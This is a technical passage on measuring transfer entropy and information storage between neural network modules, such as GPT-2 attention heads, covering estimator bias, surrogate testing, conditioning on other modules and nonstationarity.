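The errors have opposite signs, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on TE. In the copy-or-keep example, perfect predictors would have losses of 0.81 and 0.50 bits. If the first network reaches only 0.90, the estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.40. If instead the second reaches only 0.60, the estimate falls to 0.21. Losses measured on the training data can also drop below the true entropies. The larger model usually overfits more, which pushes the estimate up, as in the plug-in case.

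Several published estimators have a related problem. They rely on the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses the divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ as a maximum over all functions $f$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_P[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$$

A network represents $f$ and is trained to increase the right-hand side. DINE uses this approach to estimate the directed information rate, which is the limit of TE as the histories grow. *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) applies it to TE, written as the difference between two divergences, and trains a separate transformer for each divergence. Even if each estimate is a lower bound on its divergence, the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound on TE, and it can be negative.

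TREET's definition of TE also includes the source's value at the same step as the target's next state. When tokens are the time steps, this includes the influence of earlier layers on later ones within a token, which standard TE excludes. But it also gives positive values from later layers to earlier ones, because their activity is correlated within the token. Shifting the source back by one step restores the usual definition.

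Diffusion models can avoid subtracting two separately trained bounds. *TENDE* (Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to the target's next state and trains a network to estimate that noise. The network sometimes receives the pasts of both source and target, and sometimes only the target's. If the source's past is informative, including it changes the estimate. TE is a weighted average, over all noise levels, of the squared difference between the two estimates.

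In this form the result can't be negative, and errors common to both estimates cancel. But as Galeano Muñoz and colleagues point out, it is still neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value. It is also slow to compute. Estimating both directions for one pair of scalar series with 10,000 steps took about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, mapping all pairs of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would take about 143 days on one processor, without any surrogates.

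TENDE needs a new fit for every choice of history lengths. In *ATEMPO*, Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement by randomly varying the history lengths during training and giving the network a mask that marks which past steps it may use. A single fit then covers every combination of lengths up to a chosen maximum, and took about 5.8 minutes on their data.

### Finding which part of a module carries the transfer

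A single TE value doesn't show which units or time steps supply the information. *Which bits went where?* (Murphy, Yin and Bassett, 2024) divides it up with an information bottleneck, which compresses the source's past and penalizes every bit that gets through. At first the penalty is so high that nothing passes, and the network forecasts the target from the target's past alone. As the penalty falls, more information about the source gets through and the forecast improves. The total improvement is the TE. Using a separate bottleneck for each component or time step shows where the information came from.

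Murphy and colleagues tried this on a small binary network over 10,000 steps, where one unit stored the exclusive-or of two random sources and another copied it a step later. The one bit of TE required one bit from each source. They also reversed the method to find where the information arrived in the target. It appeared in the exclusive-or unit in half of the runs and in the copy in the other half, because both carried the same bit. A decomposition can therefore assign redundant information arbitrarily, so analysts should repeat it from several random starts.

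For large modules, this could replace choosing a summary before estimation. But Murphy and colleagues predict a stretch of the target's future rather than only its next state, so their values are not directly comparable with the entries of a module map. They also estimate TE as a difference between two lower bounds on forecasting information, so their estimate has the same weakness as a difference between losses.

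### How accurate the estimators are

Recent neural estimators do well in low dimensions. Andrews and colleagues compared seven methods on synthetic systems with known TE. ATEMPO had an average relative error of 8.3%, against 11.9% for MINE (another Donsker-Varadhan estimator), 16.3% for TENDE and 56.0% for nearest-neighbour estimation. Andrews and colleagues note that these systems were approximately Gaussian and had only one informative dimension.

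Simpler methods work better on short recordings. In another test, Andrews and colleagues refitted each estimator to separate windows of a series and checked whether it found the correct delay between source and target. With 1,000 steps per window, nearest neighbours succeeded in 92% of windows and TENDE in 88%. With 125 steps, those rates fell to 68% and 11%.

The most relevant results for large modules come from Galeano Muñoz and colleagues, who tested series with 70 dimensions in total, 35 for each side. In one system, a linear one, they added pure noise dimensions to a single related pair, which leaves TE unchanged. In another, they stacked 35 independent copies of a nonlinear pair, which multiplies TE by 35. They averaged five runs:

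| Estimator | Linear system, true TE 0.13 | Same system in reverse, true TE 0 | Stacked system, true TE 14.53, 10,000 steps | Same, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENDE (four versions) | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 4.65 to 6.94 | 10.33 to 10.86 |
| AGM (fits a chosen parametric model) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 6.79 | 6.50 |
| MINE | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
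| TREET | −1.53 | −3.02 | −0.63 | −1.08 |

All values are in nats, and the linear system had 10,000 steps. TENDE was the best method overall, but it overestimated the weak transfer by more than half and recovered less than half of the strong one at 10,000 steps. The nearest-neighbour method detected none of the weak transfer. TREET's poor result at 50,000 steps may be partly due to shorter training. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues shortened it because the default settings were numerically unstable.

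The comparison did not include the two-regression formula. By the bias calculation above, with $l = 1$ the formula should give about 0.19 for the linear system and 0.06 in the reverse direction, which is roughly as good as TENDE with far less computation. It would do much worse on the nonlinear system. Anyone who uses a neural estimator on a network should therefore run the regressions too, and look closely at the pairs of modules where the two estimates differ.

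These benchmarks are also easier than real modules in that their dimensions are independent and noise enters at every step. In a trained network, units are often strongly correlated, and one unit's value may exactly determine another's.

### Choosing the history lengths

The history lengths should be just long enough to predict the target as well as its past allows. A $k$ that is too short inflates TE, and one that is too long adds dimensions to the estimate, leaving less data for each.

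One way to choose $k$ is to compute AIS for increasing values. True AIS can never fall as $k$ grows, because extra history cannot make the best prediction worse. A biased estimate may keep rising only because its bias grows with $k$. Lizier therefore uses a nearest-neighbour estimator, which largely corrects for bias, and picks the $k$ at which estimated AIS peaks. On the heart and breathing recording that Schreiber analysed, the peak was at $k = 2$ for both series. For a model fitted by maximum likelihood, Barnett and Bossomaier suggest choosing $k$ with a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, such as Akaike's. An analyst who trains predictors can choose the $k$ with the lowest loss on new data.

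When the source's history is lengthened one step at a time with $k$ fixed, each increase in TE measures what the new step contributes beyond the more recent ones. Andrews and colleagues call the series of increases a delay profile. If influence takes five steps to arrive, the profile is close to zero until the fifth step. A map with $l = 1$ could miss that connection, even though ablating the source would have a large effect.

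Each module needs its own history length $k$, since some modules retain information for longer than others. But for a given target, the transfer entropy from every source should be estimated using the same target history, or differences between the estimates will partly reflect the choice of $k$.

### Testing against surrogates

A positive TE estimate may still be noise, so a surrogate test measures how large an estimate chance alone can produce. The analyst breaks the link between source and target, estimates TE again, and repeats this many times. The $p$-value is the share of surrogate values at least as large as the original estimate. Subtracting the average surrogate value from the original estimate also removes much of the bias.

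When the analyst breaks the link between source and target, the target's next state must stay paired with the target's own past, so that the target remains as predictable as before. Each source history must also stay intact. Lizier points out that shuffling the individual values of the source is invalid unless $l = 1$, because it destroys the order within each history. JIDT instead shuffles whole source histories among the time steps. The analyst can also rotate the source series by a random number of steps, if it is stationary, or swap source recordings between separate runs. Rotation has the advantage of keeping slow changes in the source. If the surrogates lose these changes, chance agreement between source and target can look significant. For AIS, the surrogates pair each past with a randomly chosen next state.

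The chi-squared distribution can sometimes replace the surrogates. Izzi and colleagues used it to compute $p$-values directly for their simulated neurons. Barnett and Bossomaier checked it with 100,000 simulated recordings at each of several lengths and found that the distribution converged faster when TE was zero than when it was positive. Lizier cautions that convergence is much slower for discrete variables with very uneven frequencies. A module that is active on only a few inputs produces this kind of series, so surrogates are safer for such a module.

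A map requires a test for every ordered pair of modules. With 10 modules there are 90 pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 would accept 4 or 5 false connections on average if no transfer existed. With 144 heads there are 20,592 pairs, and the average would be about 1,030. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false connection to 5%. Just to make a small enough $p$-value possible, this requires about 1,800 surrogates per pair for 10 modules and about 412,000 for 144 heads. A less strict and usually more practical method for a large map is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false connections among those accepted.

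Passing the test shows only that some dependence exists. With a long enough recording, even a tiny TE becomes significant, so a comparison with ablation should use the size of each entry as well as its $p$-value.

### Checking an estimate before using it

Agreement with expectations on real data is a weak check. In the heart and breathing recording, Galeano Muñoz and colleagues found two to three times more transfer from breathing to heart rate than in reverse and described this as consistent with earlier work. Schreiber had reported more transfer from heart rate to breathing. Nobody knows the true values, so the recording can't settle which estimate is better. An analyst can instead check the estimator in this order:

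1. **Estimate a synthetic pair of known TE.** It should match the real recording in length, number of dimensions and history lengths. The copy-or-keep system has a TE of 0.31 bits and an AIS of 0.19. Barnett and Bossomaier provide a two-way test, in which each series either copies the other's last value or flips a fresh coin. With copying probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and one step of history, the true values are 0.12 and 0.28 bits. For larger modules, the analyst can stack copies of a continuous pair or add noise dimensions, as Galeano Muñoz and colleagues did. At least one pair should be nonlinear.

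2. **Run surrogates on the real recording.** They should use the same estimator and settings as the map. If their average is close to the original estimates, the recording is too short or the modules have too many dimensions, and the analyst should reduce one of the settings before going on.

3. **Repeat the estimate on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data.** Plug-in bias is proportional to $1/N$, so once the recording is long enough, doubling the full estimate and subtracting the half-data estimate cancels most of it. An estimate that keeps rising may mean that the estimator needs more data, or that the network is deterministic and the true TE is infinite.

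The synthetic pair comes first because a stable estimate can still be wrong. In the stacked benchmark, the AGM estimate fell only from 6.79 to 6.50 nats when the data grew fivefold, and both values were less than half the true 14.53 nats.

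## Conditioning on other modules and on the input

Even with unlimited data and a perfect estimator, the TE between two modules can misrepresent their connection, because the calculation uses only the source and the target. A module in a trained network usually receives signals from many other modules and from the input. Conditional TE accounts for some of these signals, which corrects some errors but introduces others.

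### Three small wirings

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, analysed a target $Z$ whose next value is the exclusive-or of two independent streams of fair coin flips, $X$ and $Y$. An observer who knows only $X$ can predict $Z$ no better than chance, because whether $Z$ matches $X$ depends on $Y$. The TE from $X$ to $Z$ is therefore zero, as is the TE from $Y$ to $Z$, so a map of pairwise TEs shows no sources for $Z$. For an observer who already knows $Y$, however, $X$ determines $Z$, so the TE from $X$ conditioned on $Y$ is one bit, as is the TE from $Y$ conditioned on $X$.

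Now let $X$ and $Y$ be identical copies of one stream of coin flips, and let $Z$ be 1 whenever at least one of them was 1 (an OR gate). The copies always agree, so $Z$ repeats them. Each copy has a pairwise TE to $Z$ of 1 bit and a conditional TE of zero, because neither adds information about $Z$ once the observer knows the other.

In the last wiring, an input $U$, again a stream of coin flips, reaches $X$ after one step and $Y$ after two. $Y$'s next value equals $X$'s current value, so the TE from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, although no link joins them. Conditioning on the input removes this false transfer only at the right delay. The TE is zero given $U_{t-1}$, which is $Y$'s next value, but still 1 bit given only $U_t$, which hasn't reached either module yet.

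| Source and target | Pairwise TE | Conditional TE | Does a link exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, $X\to Z$ | 0 | 1 given $Y$ | Yes |
| Redundant copies, $X\to Z$ | 1 | 0 given $Y$ | Yes |
| Shared drive, $X\to Y$ | 1 | 0 given $U_{t-1}$, 1 given $U_t$ | No |

The redundant copy and the falsely linked module have the same two TE values, 1 without conditioning and 0 with it. So when a TE vanishes under conditioning, these values alone don't show whether the source had no link to the target or had a real link that duplicated another source's. Ablation doesn't always separate the two cases either, because setting one copy to 0 leaves the OR gate's output unchanged.

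### What conditioning removes and adds

James and colleagues explain these values by splitting the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: redundancy $R$, synergy $S$, and the information unique to each source, $U_X$ and $U_Y$. Then

$$I(Z;X) = U_X + R, \qquad I(Z;X\mid Y) = U_X + S$$

Conditioning on $Y$ removes the redundancy and adds the synergy, just as conditioning on the target's own past does. The exclusive-or has only synergy and the two copies have only redundancy, one bit in each case.

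The change, $S - R$, is the same for both sources. *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy* (2026) illustrates this for a generalised form of TE by simulating a weak and a strong source that drive the same target. The pairwise value was about 0.08 bits too low for each source. That was about a seventh of the strong source's true 0.55 bits, but more than half of the weak source's transfer, since its pairwise value was only about 0.05 bits. Pairwise maps can therefore understate weak connections by a much larger proportion than strong ones.

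Neither pairwise nor conditional TE is additive across sources. The pairwise TEs from the two copies total 2 bits, as do the conditional TEs from the two inputs to the exclusive-or, but $Z$ has only 1 bit of entropy in both cases. The collective TE, which treats all the sources as one, is 1 bit in each case.

Redundancy becomes a bigger problem as the number of similar modules grows. Stramaglia, Cortes and Marinazzo (2014), in *Synergy and redundancy in the Granger causal analysis of dynamical networks*, simulated a hidden signal that reached a group of variables after one step and a target after two, with independent noise in each. Conditioning on more of the group shrank the Granger causality from any one variable to the target towards zero. If the noise is as strong as the signal, the pairwise TE in this system is 0.21 bits, and conditioning on nine other members of the group lowers it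 to 0.006 bits.

Stramaglia and colleagues also give cases where conditioning is clearly better. In a chain of ten units, the conditioned analysis found the nine real links, while the pairwise analysis added indirect links between units further apart. In electrode recordings from a patient's brain just before a seizure, the pairwise analysis found no influence on the brain's surface from two deep contacts, which the conditioned analysis identified as the drivers. Stramaglia and colleagues recommend computing both versions and keeping the pairwise links that a chain of conditioned links cannot explain. These extra links may still reflect a shared cause, as in the hidden-signal simulation, so they are better read as signs of redundancy than as connections.

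### Whether transfer entropy measures a flow of information

James and colleagues define information flow from $X$ to $Y$ as information now in $Y$ whose cause lies solely in $X$'s past, and they use the exclusive-or to show that TE can include information that doesn't meet this definition. In the earlier example, where $Y$'s next value is the exclusive-or of $X$ and $Y$, the TE from $X$ is 1 bit and the AIS of $Y$ is zero, but the bit comes from the two pasts jointly. Neither past alone gives any information about $Y$'s next value. TE attributes the bit to $X$ only because its definition takes $Y$'s past into account first. In the opposite order, $Y$'s past would supply the whole bit.

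James and colleagues therefore hold that neither TE nor conditional TE measures information flow. They suspect that Ay and Polani's interventional measure has the same fault. The unique information $U_X$ would be a better candidate, but they note that researchers had not agreed on how to measure it. They don't object to using TE to measure how much one series reduces uncertainty about another.

Lizier and Prokopenko had defended that narrower reading eight years earlier. They call TE "predictive transfer" and treat the pairwise and conditional forms as complementary. In one cellular automaton, the pairwise TE from a neighbouring cell averaged 0.080 bits, and the TE conditioned on the neighbour on the other side averaged 0.193 bits. They also argue that TE counts as transfer only when the source can physically affect the target. As a check, they measured the local TE from a cell two places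 away, too far to affect the target in one step. The pairwise values looked much like those from the real neighbour, and conditioning on the cells in between reduced them to zero.

The two positions differ less than their wording suggests, because both accept TE as a measure of prediction. For a module map, the more important criticism is that a table of pairs has no entry for an effect that two modules have only together. James and colleagues suggest hypergraphs, in which one edge can join several nodes. A simpler option is to add to the table, for each target, the collective TE from selected groups of modules.

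### Choosing which modules to condition on

Conditioning on every other module quickly becomes impossible. In GPT-2 small, each pair of heads leaves 142 others, and each of those adds at least one dimension to the estimate. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, describe a greedy alternative that builds a small set of sources for one target at a time:

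1. From the target's own past, repeatedly add the time step that tells most about the next state, given the steps already chosen. Stop when the best remaining step is no longer significant.
2. Do the same with the past steps of all the other modules, conditioning on everything chosen so far.
3. Recheck each chosen source given all the others, and drop any that have become redundant.
4. Test the collective TE from the remaining sources, and discard the whole set if it isn't significant.

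Each round picks the largest of many values, so the test must account for that selection. The procedure shuffles every candidate, records the largest resulting value, and repeats this to estimate how large the maximum can be by chance. The analyst can then control the false discovery rate across targets.

Novelli and colleagues tested this method on random networks of 10 to 100 nodes with about three incoming links each. With 10,000 time steps, on average more than 98% of the links it found were real, and it found more than 98% of the real links. With shorter recordings, it missed more links but still rarely reported false ones.

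*Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* (Novelli and Lizier, 2021) compared the procedure with pairwise TE on networks of several shapes. Pairwise TE sometimes found more of the real links in short recordings. But in longer recordings, a larger share of the links it reported were false, because indirect effects produce small but genuine pairwise TEs that become significant with more data.

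One of these tests used 100 nodes in five groups of 20. Most links ran within groups, and pairwise TE was more likely to infer a false link between two unlinked nodes if they belonged to the same group. The greedy procedure produced very few false links anywhere. Pairwise TE still estimated accurately how modular the network was, so a map can show the right groups even when some individual links are wrong. On a more realistic simulation of a macaque brain, with nonlinear units and delays, the greedy procedure made more errors but was still better at avoiding false links.

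The three small wirings show the method's limits. The search for sources starts with pairwise TE, so it adds no sources on the exclusive-or. Given two identical copies, it keeps one arbitrarily. In the shared-drive wiring, $X_t$ and $U_{t-1}$ tie at 1 bit, so it may keep the false link. If $X$ were slightly noisy, the input would be the better predictor and the search would remove $X$. Novelli and colleagues consider perfect synergy and perfect redundancy unlikely in systems with random noise. This is reasonable for brain recordings, but trained networks mostly lack such noise, and their modules can duplicate one another exactly.

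The high scores also come from simulations that recorded every node and represented each as a single number. Even complete recordings can mislead when units strongly influence one another. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), summarising work by Das and Fiete, reports that in strongly recurrent networks, conditioning fails to explain away all of the correlation between units when the statistical model differs from the process that generated the data. The remaining correlation looks like extra connections. The linear two-regression estimator clearly has this mismatch when used for a module map.

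Das and Fiete found that the problem could be reduced by sampling just after a simple suppressive input had pushed the system far from its usual state. That is easy to do in an artificial network, but the recording would then capture the network's recovery from a disturbance, and the analyst would have to check that its statistics resemble those of normal operation.

### The input as a further source

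When a common driver is not recorded, TE can be misleading in one system even though it agrees with intervention in another that looks the same in the recorded variables. Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, simulated random motion in two energy landscapes with three coordinates, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. They computed TE only between $X$ and $Y$, whose joint landscape was identical in the two systems. In both, they found TE from $X$ to $Y$ at long delays and almost none from $Y$ to $X$.

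Setting $X$ from outside confirmed this in one system, where $Y$ still showed the effect after a long delay. In the other system, the effect on $Y$ faded much sooner than the TE implied. There, $Z$ moved slowly across a high barrier and drove both variables, and setting $Z$ had a lasting effect on both. Del Tatto and colleagues conclude that one-way TE is necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. However, the exclusive-or wiring shows that pairwise TE isn't necessary.

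In a trained network, the most obvious common driver is the input. The analyst always has a record of it, but must decide how much of it to condition on. Suppose that $Y$ in the shared-drive wiring copied $X$ instead of receiving the input directly. Every recorded value would be the same, so conditioning on $U_{t-1}$ would again give zero, which would now hide a real link. More generally, if a deterministic network always starts from the same state, its input history fixes the state of every module, so conditioning on the full history makes every TE in the map zero.

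Noise inside the network can make the two wirings distinguishable. Suppose that $X$ flips its copy of the input one time in ten. If $Y$ copies $X$, it also copies the flips, and the TE from $X$ to $Y$ given $U_{t-1}$ is 0.47 bits. If $Y$ receives the input directly, the flips in $X$ carry no information about $Y$, and the conditional TE is zero. Noise added only to the recording would not help, because it never reaches $Y$.

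If the network has no internal noise, an analyst can condition on a short stretch of input and repeat the estimate with longer ones. If the TE vanishes once the stretch covers a particular delay, it probably depends on the input at that delay, whether or not the source relayed that input. Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they fit a neuron's response to a stimulus together with its coupling to other neurons. According to *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, common fitting methods typically give biased results, partly because different combinations of parameters can explain the same data. Selecting which parameters to include before estimating their values reduced the bias.

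### Storage that belongs to the input

The input can distort AIS too, as in the earlier case of a module that only passes on a slowly changing signal. In *On active information storage in input-driven systems*, Obst, Boedecker and colleagues (2013) calculated the effect for a unit that forwards a binary input. If the input is a stream of coin flips, the unit's AIS is zero. If each input value instead repeats the previous one with probability 0.7, the AIS is about 0.12 bits, all of it due to the pattern in the input.

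AIS can also fail to detect storage. Another of their units outputs the exclusive-or of the current input and its own last output, so it must remember one bit. When the input is a stream of coin flips, the outputs are also indistinguishable from coin flips, so the AIS is zero.

Their correction conditions on the input that arrives with the new state:

$$AIS^U_Y = I\big(Y_{t+1};\, Y_t^{(k)} \mid U_{t+1}\big)$$

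This gives 0 bits for the forwarding unit and 1 bit for the exclusive-or unit with either input. Ordinary AIS does not approach these values with longer histories in these examples, although Obst and colleagues say it would. The forwarding unit stays at 0.12 bits because older inputs add no information to the latest one, and the exclusive-or unit driven by coin flips stays at zero.

The correction depends on the delay, as conditional TE does. If the forwarding unit passes on its input one step late, conditioning on $U_{t+1}$ leaves about 0.10 bits of apparent storage, and also conditioning on $U_t$ removes it. Conditioning on the entire input history would also remove the exclusive-or unit's one bit of real storage if its starting state is known, because its output can then be computed without its past.

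Obst and Boedecker (2013) point out in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks* that information transfer needs a similar definition for driven systems. The natural version conditions TE on the same input steps as the corrected AIS. Using the same steps keeps the two quantities comparable, so they still add up to a share of the target's uncertainty given the input.

### When all modules share one residual stream

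A transformer combines all of these difficulties. As Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, sets out, the residual stream that enters a layer at token position $i$ is an exact sum:

$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

The first two terms encode the token and its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ in an earlier layer has added. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes that because these contributions add up, any component can influence any later one, even in non-adjacent layers. Lizier and Prokopenko's advice to measure TE only from physically possible sources therefore excludes very little here. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads in earlier layers could affect a head in the last layer, as could the model's other earlier components.

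Pairwise measures are especially hard to interpret in such a system. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* uses the time-delayed mutual information between heads to find that the heads that combine information are concentrated in the middle layers. Heads also share information because they respond to the same words, so these values can't identify connections, though they may well describe accurately what the heads' activity has in common. Conditioning on the target's past would not fix this if the source held information about the text that the target's past lacked.

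A difference in detail between two heads' signals can also make information appear to flow in one direction. Del Tatto and colleagues analysed a random process with three states in which $X$ identified the exact state and $Y$ showed only whether the process was in the third state. TE was positive from $X$ to $Y$ and exactly zero in reverse because $X$ described the process more completely. In another of their simulations, the slower of two otherwise equivalent variables appeared to be the source. Two heads that read the same stream could produce the same pattern if one head's recording kept more detail or changed more slowly.

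In a deterministic model, conditioning on the full text makes every TE zero, as does conditioning on any complete input history. Conditioning on the current token alone avoids this, but GPT-2 has more than 50,000 possible tokens, so in practice the analyst would have to use a short summary of the token's embedding. Part of the token's influence would then remain in the TE.

Model weights can help narrow the search. Wang scores pairs of components by how closely the directions one writes to match the directions the other reads from. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs score far from the level expected by chance, some above it and others below. An analyst could use the writers most strongly aligned with a target as the first candidates for its conditioning set. This could miss components that influence the target indirectly through a third component. A high score also shows only that the weights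 permit communication, and the model may not use it on a given text.

Treating heads that carry similar information as one module would deal with much of the redundancy. The collective TE from the group includes the information its members share, whereas conditioning each head's TE on the other heads would remove it. The matching ablation would have to replace the whole group's outputs at once.

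## Changing statistics and long memory

Every estimator described so far pools the time steps of a recording, treating each as a draw from the same distribution. This assumes stationarity. The joint distribution of the source's past, the target's past and the target's next state must stay the same across all pooled steps, which a constant average does not guarantee.

Trained networks often break the assumption that statistics stay the same over time. A task may start with a stimulus, continue with a delay and end with a response, and a module can behave differently in each phase. A recurrent network usually starts from a hidden state of zeros and takes some steps to settle. A language model first processes a prompt and then its own output, which it usually predicts better.

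The statistics of activations also change with position in a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of two language models' activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. This dimension, calculated across many texts at each position, rose steadily from earlier to later positions. The correlation between activations a given distance apart also changed with position. Both changes were almost absent in stationary surrogate data.

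### Two modules with no connection

Suppose two binary modules, $X$ and $Y$, have no connection. In the first half of a long task, each is 1 with probability 0.1, independently at every step. In the second half, the probability is 0.9. Within either half, TE and AIS are both zero.

We now pool the whole task, with $k = l = 1$. $Y$ is 1 half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. $Y$ keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, because both steps nearly always fall in the same half. The remaining uncertainty is 0.68 bits, so the AIS is 0.32 bits.

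$X$ then gives a second clue about which half the task is in. In the 82% of steps where $X$ and $Y$ agree, the uncertainty about $Y$'s next value falls to 0.50 bits. In the other 18%, the two clues cancel and leave 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.59 bits, so the TE from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.09 bits, as is the TE from $Y$ to $X$. More data will not remove these values, because they are correct for the pooled distribution.

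| Estimate, with $l = 1$ | TE | AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, $k = 1$ | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Pooled, $k = 2$ | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Pooled, $k = 4$ | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Within either half | 0 | 0 |

A longer target history reduces the false transfer because $Y$'s own past then reveals the phase. But it increases the false storage, which approaches 0.53 bits.

Changing statistics can also alter the TE across a real connection. In the copy-or-keep system, if $X$ is 1 nine times in ten instead of half the time, the TE drops from 0.31 to 0.18 bits, although $Y$ still copies $X$ just as often. Wollstadt (2017) suggests in *Measuring Information Processing in Neural Data* that the TE between two brain areas may have been lower in anaesthetised ferrets because the source produced less information. A difference in TE between two phases of a task is therefore weak evidence that the network has rerouted information.

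### Estimating across runs, or within a phase

The ensemble method avoids pooling over time. The analyst runs the network many times, fixes one time step, and treats the runs as the samples. In the two-module example, this gives zero for both quantities at any step away from the switch. The runs must differ, so a deterministic network needs a different input for each run.

*Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series* (Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues, 2014) tested a compromise that pools data across runs and over a short time window. In 150 simulated runs of two chaotic systems that were connected only during the middle third of each run, the method found significant TE in a window during that third and none in windows before or after it.

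The main drawback is the amount of data needed, because a thousand runs provide only a thousand samples for each time step, however long the runs are. In another simulation, Wollstadt and colleagues needed 10,000 samples to recover a delay of 45 milliseconds to within 5%, and with 500 samples their estimate was 54 milliseconds. The method also takes a lot of computing time, since every window needs its own estimates and surrogates. Mapping 14 brain sources in one person and one window took 93 hours on average, even with a graphics processor. Running a trained network again is much easier than repeating a brain experiment, so computing time is likely to limit module maps more than data does.

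If the analyst knows when the phases change, conditioning on the phase is simpler. This gives the average of the TEs within the phases, weighted by phase length. Splitting the recording instead gives a separate map for each phase, which shows whether the connections differ. Both methods leave fewer samples for estimating each distribution, and with two equal phases the plug-in bias doubles. Conditioning can also hide real transfer. If $X$'s function is to signal the phase change to $Y$, $X$ adds no information about $Y$ once the phase is known.

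Drift with position has no clear boundaries, so the analyst has to choose them, for example by splitting the sequence every hundred tokens. Start-up effects are easier to handle because the first steps can be discarded, as Lizier and colleagues did with the first 30 steps of every run in their study of cellular automata.

A quick test for drift is to compare each module's mean and variance between the first and second halves of a run. This would detect the drift in the two-module example, where the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but not a connection that switches on halfway without changing either module's mean or variance.

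### Surrogates that keep the shared trend

In the two-module example, shuffling the time points of $X$ destroys its link to the phase. With 1,000 steps, the average surrogate TE is about 0.001 bits, so the original 0.09 looks like strong evidence of a connection. Rotating $X$ by a random number of steps is also misleading. The surrogate TE falls to about zero for a quarter turn and returns to 0.09 only for a half or full turn, so the original is at the top of the surrogate range.

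Shuffling whole runs avoids this by pairing the source from one run with the target from another at the same time steps. Both still go through the same phases, so the surrogates also average about 0.09 bits and the original value doesn't stand out from them. The phases have to line up, so runs with prompts of different lengths need to be aligned where generation begins.

Walker and Newhall (2018), in *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method*, compared shuffling runs with shuffling individual spike times on simulated spiking neurons. Shuffling runs found more of the real connections. At a nominal 5%, its false-positive rates were 3.6% to 7.7%, compared with 1.4% to 5.4% for shuffling spike times. The neurons had a constant drive and therefore no shared trend, so missing real connections is a separate weakness of time shuffling. For a single long recording,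 Walker and Newhall suggest shuffling blocks longer than the time information takes to cross the network. If the recording has phases, each block should stay within one phase.

Shuffling runs can also mislead when the runs are different texts. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are each 1 with probability 0.1 throughout half of the texts and 0.9 throughout the rest. The ensemble method then gives the same false values as before, 0.09 and 0.32 bits, and shuffling the texts makes the false TE look significant.

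In language models, average activations differ between texts. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions in a text. When the positions were far apart, the similarity reached a plateau, which was higher in deeper layers. The plateau arose because each text has its own average activation, and subtracting that average removed the plateau.

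Subtraction works for the linear estimator, but it can make the plug-in estimator worse. In the binary example, it turns 0 and 1 into −0.1 and 0.9 for some texts and into −0.9 and 0.1 for others. Each value then identifies the kind of text, and the false AIS rises from 0.32 bits to 1 bit. It is safer to shuffle the source's histories only within the same text and phase, so that the surrogates keep both kinds of shared level.

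### When the past matters for longer than the history

When the target history is too short, a TE can come entirely from the target's own memory. Suppose $Y$ repeats its value from two steps earlier with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes the opposite value. $X$ has no effect on $Y$ but copies it one step late, so the current value of $X$ is the value $Y$ will probably take next.

With $k = 1$, the analyst conditions only on $Y$'s current value, which gives no information about the next one. The AIS of $Y$ is therefore zero, and the TE from $X$ to $Y$ is 0.71 bits. With $k = 2$, the AIS is 0.71 bits and the TE is zero. Ablating $X$ would leave $Y$ unchanged, so a map with $k = 1$ would disagree with the ablation solely because of the choice of $k$.

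In a recurrent network, information can leave a module, pass through others and return many steps later. Lizier and colleagues argue that no finite history length $k$ is enough in general when parts influence each other in both directions. In one cellular automaton, local TE with $k = 1$ could not separate travelling patterns from the repeating background. The patterns were visible once $k$ reached 6 and clearer at $k = 16$, but the average TE was still changing at 16, the longest history they tried. For a background that repeats every $p$ steps, they suggest a $k$ of at least $p - 1$.

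Attention can reach even further back, because a head can read from any earlier token in its context. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. They would account for some of the variance of any vector, since 500 directions span a sizeable part of the space. Still, no estimator described above could use a history of 500 full activation vectors.

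Memory also differs between layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo added up the similarity over all distances in five language models, and the total rose roughly steadily with depth. After they subtracted each text's average, the total levelled off in the second half of the network. Using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that are easier to interpret, they also found that features in deeper layers generally stayed active for more consecutive tokens. If attention heads follow the same pattern, using the same short $k$ for every head will inflate the TE into deeper heads more than into early ones, and the map will show a trend with depth that comes partly from the choice of $k$.

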